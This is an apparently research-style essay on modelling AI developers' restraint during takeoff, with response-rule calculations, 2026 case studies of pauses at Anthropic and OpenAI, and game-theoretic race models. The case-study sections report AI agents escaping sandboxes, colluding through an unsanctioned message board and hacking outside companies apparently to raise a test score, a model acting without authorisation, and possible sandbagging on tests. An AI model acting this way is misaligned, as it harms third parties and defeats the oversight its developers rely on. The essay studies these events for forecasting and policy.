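D stays level when 4 × m × u = 2, so the developer has to choose u = 0.5/m. The table also shows how much research computing power this would leave under Gan's square-root formula, what value D would settle at under the proportional rule u = 1 − 0.5D, and how far capability would rise in three months at full speed.

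| Research speed-up (m) | u that keeps D level | Research computing power, as a share of the full-speed amount | D where u = 1 − 0.5D settles | Capability gained in three months at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 1 unit |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.5 | 2 units |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 | 5 units |
| 10 | 5% | 0.25% | 1.9 | 10 units |

The faster AI makes research, the more speed the developer has to give up to keep the same margin. In every row where D stays constant, capability advances at 2 units a year, but the developer forgoes 2 units a year at m = 1 and 38 at m = 10. If all developers kept D constant, takeoff would move at the speed of safety research, however strong the feedback loop in AI research became.

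The proportional rule keeps the margin constant only if the developer strengthens its reaction. With c fixed at 0.5, the developer tolerates a D of 1 at the beginning and almost 2 at the end, but never more than 2, because u reaches zero at D = 2. To hold D at 1 throughout, it would have to raise c from 0.5 to 0.95 as m rose from 1 to 10.

The incident rule is the least effective. At m = 1, two accidents a year with six-month pauses happen to keep D level on average. At m = 10, the developer would need an accident about every ten days of development to keep D level. If accidents became only somewhat more frequent as AI improved, D would rise without limit.

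These calculations assume that AI speeds up capability research but not safety research. If it sped up both by the same factor, u = 50% would be enough at every value of m. Gan considers an intermediate case, in which stronger models make safety research three times as productive and capability research ten times as productive. In the example, safety research would then move at 6 units a year at m = 10, and u would be 15% instead of 5%. How much developers give up through restraint therefore depends about as much on how much safety work AI can do as on how much capability work it can do.

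A related argument is that slowing AI down also slows safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument but concludes that countries should not race. Researchers may need powerful models both as assistants and as objects of study, because findings from weak models might not carry over to strong ones. Suppose safety advances by 1 unit a year on its own and by another half unit for each unit of capability gained. The u that keeps D level is the same as in the table, but during a pause D now falls by only 1 unit a year instead of 2, so a given reduction takes twice as long. If all safety progress depended on capability gains, a pause would not reduce D at all. The argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against moderate slowdowns.

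### When a developer measures its own models late

A response rule depends on the capability a developer has measured, which may be out of date because research continues while the developer finishes training a model, tests it and interprets the results. If this takes three months in the example, capability overshoots a threshold rule's trigger by 1 unit at m = 1 and by 10 units at m = 10.

The safety threshold rises by half a unit during those three months, so D overshoots it by 0.5 at m = 1 and by 9.5 at m = 10. The developer then has to wait for safety to catch up at 2 units a year. This takes another three months at m = 1 and four years and nine months at m = 10, and a dangerous model exists throughout.

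Delay can also turn a gradual rule into a series of pauses. With the rule u = 1 − 0.5D and a three-month delay, D still settles as long as m stays below about 3. At higher values, the developer responds to an outdated D and overcorrects. At m = 10, if the developer starts from D = 0 at full speed, D would rise to about 10.5. The developer would then pause for more than four years, after which D would swing between roughly 1.5 and 3.6 as the developer alternated between moving slowly and stopping.

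Gan's scenario suggests how serious this could be if progress accelerates as the AI improves. At full speed, the second half of the capability range takes about the last 3 of the 18 months. A developer with a three-month delay could reach the end of takeoff before finding out that it had passed the midpoint. For the same reason, the LessWrong post *AI breakout time* warns that the higher a pause threshold is, the less time anyone who ignores it needs to advance by a given amount.

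One remedy is to stop early. To keep D from rising above zero in the example, a developer with a three-month delay has to stop when its frontier is half a unit below the safety threshold at m = 1, and 9.5 units below it at m = 10. It can calculate that buffer only if it knows how fast its capabilities are about to grow, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, and they understand little about the feedback from AI that automates its own development. The report appeared in February, before METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic, but those estimates also have a wide range.

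Measurements can be wrong as well as late. To avoid tighter limits, a company might train its models to do badly on the tests that trigger them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by checking the company's research for signs of it. It also recommends including some private tests.

A fixed limit on computing power avoids the problem of measuring capability, because auditors can check how chips are used without knowing how capable the resulting model is. But the limit does not respond to what the model can do, so if AI research is unexpectedly productive, the developer will keep to its limit while D grows. Whether a forecaster should expect developers to use thresholds or fixed limits therefore depends partly on how long they take to measure a model compared with how long they take to build the next one.

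### Do capability and safety belong on one scale?

Subtracting safety from capability may seem invalid because they are different kinds of quantity. A model's capability covers many skills, while its safety depends on things like monitoring, security and how well researchers understand the model's motives. Carlsmith concedes in a note that capability is extremely multi-dimensional, but replies that the picture extends naturally to many dimensions, where the aim is to stay out of unsafe regions.

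Gan's model gives a more precise answer because it measures capability and safety knowledge in separate units and combines them only through their effects on the hazard rate. Suppose that state hazard doubles with each unit of capability and halves with each unit of safety knowledge, so that one unit of knowledge offsets one unit of capability. These assumptions allow both to be placed on a single scale. The safety threshold is the capability at which the hazard rate equals the most that a developer will accept, and D = 3 means a hazard rate eight times as high. If the hazard grew less regularly, D = 3 would correspond to different hazard rates at different levels of capability, and the modeller would do better to put the hazard rate directly into the response rule.

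This answer shows that the subtraction can make sense, but it does not supply the numbers. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. In the scenario, each month reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. That figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan also assumes that such regulation is equivalent to a year's pause. The amount of safety traded for each gain in capability therefore rests on two guesses, and a forecaster should run the model with a wide range of values for it.

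Each danger needs its own distance, D, because a model might be well within the safety range for cyberattacks and far outside it for help with biological weapons. A cautious developer would set u by the largest D. But this could be needlessly restrictive, since the developer might be able to remove one dangerous skill and continue developing the rest. Carlsmith warns that thinking in terms of a single "AI capability" obscures such options. Narrower or less autonomous systems might provide many of the benefits with less of the danger, so restraint can mean changing which systems are built as well as slowing development.

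AI's ability to do AI research matters more to a takeoff forecast than its other skills because it determines m. A developer that stops improving this skill slows the whole feedback loop, even if its models keep improving at translation or medical diagnosis. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project suggests that a capability measure for regulators might focus on AI research ability. A modeller who used that ability as the scale for D would be measuring restraint in the same units as the feedback loop, but would still have to guess where the safety threshold lies.

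## Do AI developers hold back when a model alarms them?

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed releases or stopped part of their training several times in 2026 because of what their models had done or might be able to do. The halts lasted weeks, and other research usually continued.

| Developer and month | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | General release | About nine weeks | Release of a similar model with more safeguards |
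| OpenAI, July and August | AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other companies | Some research uses of models, then part of training | Two weeks for the training, longer for some other work | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Signs that the Astra model might reach the "Critical" cyber level | Part of Astra's development, and its release | Under five weeks | Launch, after OpenAI set out its safeguards |
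| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days by the shortest account | Offline training environments |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; unfinished security and alignment work | First stage of training the next model | At least six weeks | Still in force |
| Anthropic, November | Any new model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | The 14 days run out |

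### Withheld by Anthropic, then by the government

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

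This pause applied to deployment, so Anthropic's own research could continue. The alarm may not have been fully justified. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Developers respond to the danger they perceive, which may be greater or less than the actual danger.

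Three days after the June release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that summer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

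Anthropic had already decided that the models were safe enough to release, so the 19-day withdrawal was not restraint on its part. A forecaster who counted it as restraint would overestimate the company's caution. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI announced that it had matched each version's safeguards to its capabilities, which sounds like a gradual response rule, but the government's request could have led to a limited release without such a rule.

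The government may have been responding to capability too. Axios credits the Mythos disclosure with pushing the Trump administration to become a gatekeeper. A takeoff model could therefore also include a response rule for governments, but the events of 2026 give little idea of what that rule should be. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in September, after a summer of further incidents, President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

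### What OpenAI stopped after its agents broke out

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems, apparently to get a higher score. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The number of known victims grew as OpenAI investigated. Axios counted at least two affected companies at the end of July, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had hacked Hugging Face and four other services.

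In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company describes several overlapping halts:

- Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
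- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller runs continued, partly to check whether the new safeguards worked.
- A significant number of other research jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue.

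A single value of u, the developer's speed, describes this badly because some work stopped for a few days, some stopped for weeks, and some never stopped. The first halt probably interrupted safety research that needed models to run code. OpenAI then moved that research to the secure systems first, which protected the growth of the safety threshold more than the growth of capability.

Someone who watched only OpenAI's releases would have missed most of this. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman still expected a new model soon and thought the two-week training pause would affect later releases. Forecasters who estimate restraint from gaps between releases will therefore detect it late and have trouble separating it from whatever else happened in the interval.

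Some of the slowdown continues after the pause. OpenAI estimates that running a model with its new monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power. If this applied to all research computing, the same chips would do about 83% as much research, and progress would slow by about 9% under Gan's square-root formula. The real effect should be smaller, because the monitoring covers only part of the research.

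The break-in also gives a rough idea of how late a developer can notice a problem. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. That delay seems comparable to the three months in the earlier worked example, and it came when AI was already doing a good deal of the research.

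### An August warning about Astra

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and would scale up testing and security before any release.

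The hold on Astra was short. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post dated 1 September on the model's critical capabilities and safeguards. By 11 September, less than five weeks after the warning, Astra had launched and its users were straining the company's computing capacity. That could mean either that OpenAI already had most of the safeguards ready or that it accepted a lower standard than the word "Critical" suggests.

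OpenAI attributes its slowdown that summer to both the break-in and the Astra evidence, so the two-week pause doesn't show how long the company would have stopped for either one alone. This limits what a modeller can learn from the pause, because a response to the break-in would be evidence about incident rules, and a response to the Astra evidence about threshold rules.

### A second escape in September

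OpenAI's next halt covered more of its work. It paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error and describes it as limited.

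The escape is the better explanation for the pause, because the later reports and OpenAI's follow-up are all about containment in training. The first reports could easily suggest a different trigger. Condon's headline links the pause to agents that had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, a few hours before news of the pause. A researcher who compiled a dataset from the headlines would have recorded the wrong cause.

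Accounts also differ on how long the halt lasted. The shortest length given is 11 days, from 20 September. Condon places the decision on 25 September, and OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed work. The halt therefore lasted between 11 days and nearly five weeks, and different parts of the work may have restarted at different times.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape and new routes to the internet. These findings count in OpenAI's favour because they show the test was more than a formality, but the company ran the test and judged the result itself. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced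 security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI then restarted reinforcement learning and internal use, with a ban on internet access during frontier training.

In a takeoff model, this would be a development pause that ended in tighter sandboxing. The speed u returns to near its old value, but the safety threshold is higher and the AI models may be a little less useful for research. If developers usually end pauses this way, a takeoff model that resets everything after each pause will leave out the lasting part of the response.

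The second escape also shows that OpenAI was too confident when the first halt ended, at least about one part of its systems. In August, it reported new controls to isolate riskier work from the internet, but about five weeks later an agent in training was on the internet. OpenAI seems to expect more problems of this kind, since it told reporters in September that it would probably have to "hit pause" again. If simulated developers can resume work when they feel confident, the simulation should also include the possibility that their confidence is mistaken.

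### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown that no accident had prompted. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Amodei thinks development has entered a period dangerous enough that companies should slow down to get through it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

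Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Anthropic's own measures. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest. It wants to use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse detection improves.

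The most unusual measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During this period, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it immediately. Amodei wants the law to require every company near the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days.

This wait is a much shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, and it too becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. If a new model arrives every six months, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of capability research for 8% of the time before its successor arrives. If a new model arrives every two months, that rises to 23%, and a 60-day wait would keep each model out for almost the whole interval. The previous model remains available during the wait, so how much the wait slows research depends on how much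 better the new model is.

Waiting fourteen days may delay a company very little at present. A company that would have spent two weeks testing a model before letting its researchers use it loses no time by promising to wait. Anthropic also decides which of its models count as advancing the frontier. The pretraining delay is stronger evidence of restraint, because Anthropic had planned to start in November and Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

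Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so forecasters should hesitate to assume they will last throughout takeoff. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

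### Did the companies follow rules they had announced?

A safety framework is a response rule that a developer publishes in advance. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and the safeguards each level of capability will require. If the developer keeps to it, outsiders can predict its reaction from the test results. But a developer can rewrite its framework before the rule takes effect, and some companies have loosened theirs.

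Astra is the clearest case of such a rule. OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level, which a modeller could represent by setting the effective threshold somewhat below the official one. The framework left OpenAI to decide how much to slow down and when its safeguards were good enough, so it was a better guide to whether the company would react than to how strongly.

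OpenAI improvised most of its response to the July break-in. It had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every training run or use of a model with tools. In its August statement, the company concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. A similar gap appeared when an OpenAI model that worked on long tasks inside the company, including a piece of mathematical research, took actions its users had not authorised. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company halted access, added tests, improved the model's alignment, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions.

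Those halts would not fit a response rule based on capability alone. When agents escape from a sandbox that their developer thought secure, the developer learns mainly that its safeguards are weaker than it believed. The capability frontier hasn't moved, but the developer lowers its estimate of the safety threshold, so the estimated gap between the two grows. This fits Altman's explanation in August, which Liu reports as saying that OpenAI would act if it felt that capabilities were advancing faster than safety and alignment. A model of this needs random incidents that reveal weak safeguards, as well as a steadily rising capability curve.

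OpenAI had made broader promises in earlier years. In its statement of principles, it expected periods in which it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. Elsewhere it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. These statements made later restraint less surprising, but they named no measurable trigger. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as explaining that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", which leaves the decision to their judgement.

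The incidents did lead to more definite rules. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) describes the pause that follows as automatic. OpenAI's own August description is weaker, saying that on-call teams are "expected to pause the activity". Someone under pressure to finish a run might hesitate to do so, a risk that an automatic pause would avoid. Anthropic has a similar system, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Both systems apply to individual tasks or runs, not to the decision whether to train a stronger model.

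OpenAI started on that larger question during the September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI described the safety case as an aspiration and its guidelines as initial, so they were not yet a rule that outsiders could check.

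Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a piece with the same title, Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, says the statement proposes limits that change over time and a duty to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to saying that "there are no limits".

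That criticism goes too far, since a sensible limit has to rise as safety work progresses. But Downes has identified the weak point. If the developer decides when to raise the limit and which safeguards are adequate, the rule will restrain it only as much as it wants. The proposal to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, would make capability easier to check but would not settle how good the safeguards have to be.

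### Could the companies have had other reasons?

Some of these halts may not have been restraint. Delays at Google, Meta and xAI in 2026 had ordinary explanations, such as weak performance or infrastructure problems. Outsiders can rarely check such explanations. Liu reports that some commenters suspected OpenAI of presenting a disappointing training run as a safety pause. Others saw the announcement as marketing.

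The July break-in had outside victims and METR investigated it independently, so OpenAI did not invent the danger, though the pause may also have been convenient. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and disappointed some shareholders. These finances gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep going, which makes the pause more believable as restraint, but they also gave it a strong reason to find a respectable explanation for a failed run.

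A shortage of chips is a more specific possibility. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with rival companies at the time. Less training would have freed some computing power for customers, so the September halt may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time. But the shortage cannot easily explain the earlier halt, which began before Astra launched. It also doesn't explain why the September halt covered evaluation and tool use, or why OpenAI then paid for extra monitoring and isolation.

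Anthropic also had something to gain from its November announcement. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of a motive, but it shows that restraint need not upset investors. A model that counts slowing down only as a commercial loss may therefore overestimate its cost.

On balance, fear of what the models might do seems to have been a large part of the reason for OpenAI's halts. The case that fear also explains the 14-day wait is weaker, because the wait may make little difference.

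### How much can a forecaster learn from so few cases?

The known cases come from companies that chose to publicise them. OpenAI halted training after both of its most prominent escapes, but two cases are too few to rule out a fairly weak tendency to pause. A company that halted after only 22% of such incidents would still do so twice in a row about 5% of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. Condon mentions six other published OpenAI reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models, but only two halts in development. By that count, the company halted development after two of at least eight disclosed problems, or a quarter at most. Many of the others may have been too minor to justify a halt. Outsiders don't know how many more problems there were, or how many alarming results both companies saw but did not act on. Liu adds that Anthropic disclosed three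 intrusions during its model tests in July. A forecaster would need to know what Anthropic stopped after each of them to estimate its response rule.

The evidence is weakest on how much more developers hold back as the danger grows. In late September Altman still called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe event OpenAI had seen, yet the less severe escape in September led to a broader halt. Perhaps OpenAI was more cautious because its models had become more capable, because it had already failed once, or because public attention was greater amid calls for the whole industry to slow down. Each explanation implies a different equation for restraint. If capability was the reason, restraint should keep strengthening through takeoff, but if the reason was public attention, it could fade as people get used to incidents.

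These cases rule out the assumption that developers never react, and they give a starting range of 11 days to about nine weeks for the length of a halt. A simulation could draw from that range for the present, but it would need a much wider one for later years, when models will be more capable and a halt may cost more. It should also include some runs in which the developer notices nothing for months.

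## Why would competition wear restraint away?

A developer that halts training for six weeks gives its rivals six weeks to catch up or pull further ahead. If the rivals keep going, or the developer fears they will, it has a reason to end the halt early and avoid the next one. Erosion means that developers weaken or abandon restraint for this reason. Researchers usually study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

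### The argument in four premises

The argument assumes that safety measures slow developers down. Tests take weeks, and isolation and monitoring use chips that could have gone into research. Some safety work recovers its cost because customers also want models that do what they are told, but a halt in training necessarily slows development.

The argument also assumes that developers benefit from being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists influence over standards, access to new markets and military advantage among the possible rewards.

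Another premise is that a disaster harms everyone. A developer that holds back is still exposed to the models of those that don't, so its restraint only partly protects it. A developer that speeds up endangers its rivals' businesses as well as its own, but counts only its own loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that, with three equal labs, each lab counts a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the industry.

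Finally, no developer can control what its rivals do. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. But as Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

Competition can wear restraint away even when executives are not reckless. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. They describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which competition pushes each company away from a result most of them want.

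### When is racing the best choice?

Abraham and colleagues model the premises as a simple game between two countries, though the same calculations apply to two companies. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking at most or all tasks) gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the risk of disaster reduces both payoffs by c.

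Whatever the rival does, racing improves a developer's odds, and the improvement is worth

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Racing adds the cost c only if the rival is holding back, because a racing rival has already created the danger. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so g is 2. The table gives one developer's payoffs when c is 1, with those for when c is 3 in brackets.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
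|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 6 (6) | 3 (1) |
| Developer races | 7 (5) | 5 (3) |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both developers race and each gets 5, although each would have got 6 if both had restrained. When c is 3, the game is a trust game, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, and each developer prefers to match its rival's choice.

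A developer in a trust game has to guess whether its rival will restrain. If p is the chance that it will, restraint is the better choice when p × c is greater than g. The developer has to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint if c is 3, but only more than 20% sure if c is 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is the worse choice even if the developer is certain that its rival will restrain. In a trust game, restraint can therefore erode without anyone changing their mind about the danger. If c is 3, a rumour that a rival has secretly resumed training will end a pause if it lowers p from 70% to 60%.

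These results depend on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the choices would change if a second racer added to the danger, because a developer would then have some reason to hold back even if its rival was racing.

Which game describes AI depends mostly on how dangerous people think it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, calculates the point at which one game becomes the other. It assumes that if nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and that the first superintelligence can block any later one. The race is then a trust game when

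probability of doom > value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the probability of doom has to exceed 10%. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a developer whose rival has paused will not lose. The badness of losing does affect how much trust a developer needs before it will pause. One reader of the post objected that leaders might value winning very highly if they hope advanced AI will save them from dying of old age. If they value winning as much as they fear doom, the threshold rises to 50%.

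Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries also face a trust dilemma, because an AI that would give one country a decisive military advantage would make the race to build it extremely dangerous. This is persuasive for governments that believe both claims, but a government that believes in the military advantage and doubts the danger is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How far does safety fall?

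Developers can also cut safety by degrees. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of n teams chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1 and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

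Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε (epsilon). The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ / (e × n)

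If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If enmity (e) is also 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but with five teams the chance of disaster is still 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe.

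Enmity depends partly on how the winner shares the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and all firms value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep. Under the paper's formula, enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. With two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%.

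In this model, some team always builds the AI, so the teams cannot agree to stop. The model therefore describes how competition lowers safety standards better than it describes how competition ends a pause.

### How caution loses by imitation

Besides calculating, companies copy rivals that seem to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates this with evolutionary game theory. Virtual developers race in pairs. An unsafe developer works faster than a safe one (1.5 times as fast in the main example) and avoids the cost of precautions, but it risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The better a developer does, the more likely others are to copy its strategy.

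In a short race, the final prize matters much more than sales along the way. If the prize is worth 1 for each round a safe developer needs to finish, two safe developers share it and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer with a 60% chance of a setback gets 1.5 × 40%, or 0.6, against a safe one, which gets almost nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.3 each. Each developer does better by racing unsafely whatever the other does, so these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

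Han and colleagues find that unsafe strategies take over when the chance of a setback is below

1 − 1 / (3 × speed advantage)

or 78% in the example. But everyone would be better off safe whenever the chance is above 1 − 1 / speed advantage, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation therefore leads developers to a result that is worse for all of them. Below 33%, the faster progress is worth the setbacks, and Han and colleagues think that enforcing safety would do more harm than good.

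Part of that middle range is a trust game. If the chance of a setback is 70%, an unsafe developer gets only 0.45 against a safe one, so a developer facing a safe rival does best by being safe too. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe developers average 0.25 and unsafe ones about 0.34, so others copy the unsafe ones. Making a race dangerous enough to become a trust game may therefore not preserve restraint.

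In this model, safe strategies usually win when the prize is very distant, because steady income then counts for more. A fast takeoff would look more like the short race. Adding developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move did not make the short race safe, and adding more competitors widened the range of conditions in which unsafe play does harm.

Imitation plausibly explains how habits spread among companies, such as how many weeks they spend testing a model. It fits a single catastrophe less well, because nobody would be left to learn from it. The result also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behaviour when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The few leading AI companies all compete with one another, which is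 closer to Han's original set-up.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The models so far treat the competitors as equals or leave them ignorant of who is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two countries with a known gap between them decide whether to race to superintelligence. Four quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is the leader's head start.
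- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both countries. A C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), reduces the effect of a head start on who wins.

If the winner paused for safety, its AI is safe. If it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a country faster, so if the rivals are equal and σ is 0.1, racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

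Each country has two thresholds. It should pause if its rival pauses when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C > (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1

Here r is the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The table applies these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, for equal rivals and for a gap of 0.2. With that gap, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same policy.

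| Outcome, with Roussel's name for it | C with equal rivals | C with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust (Trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

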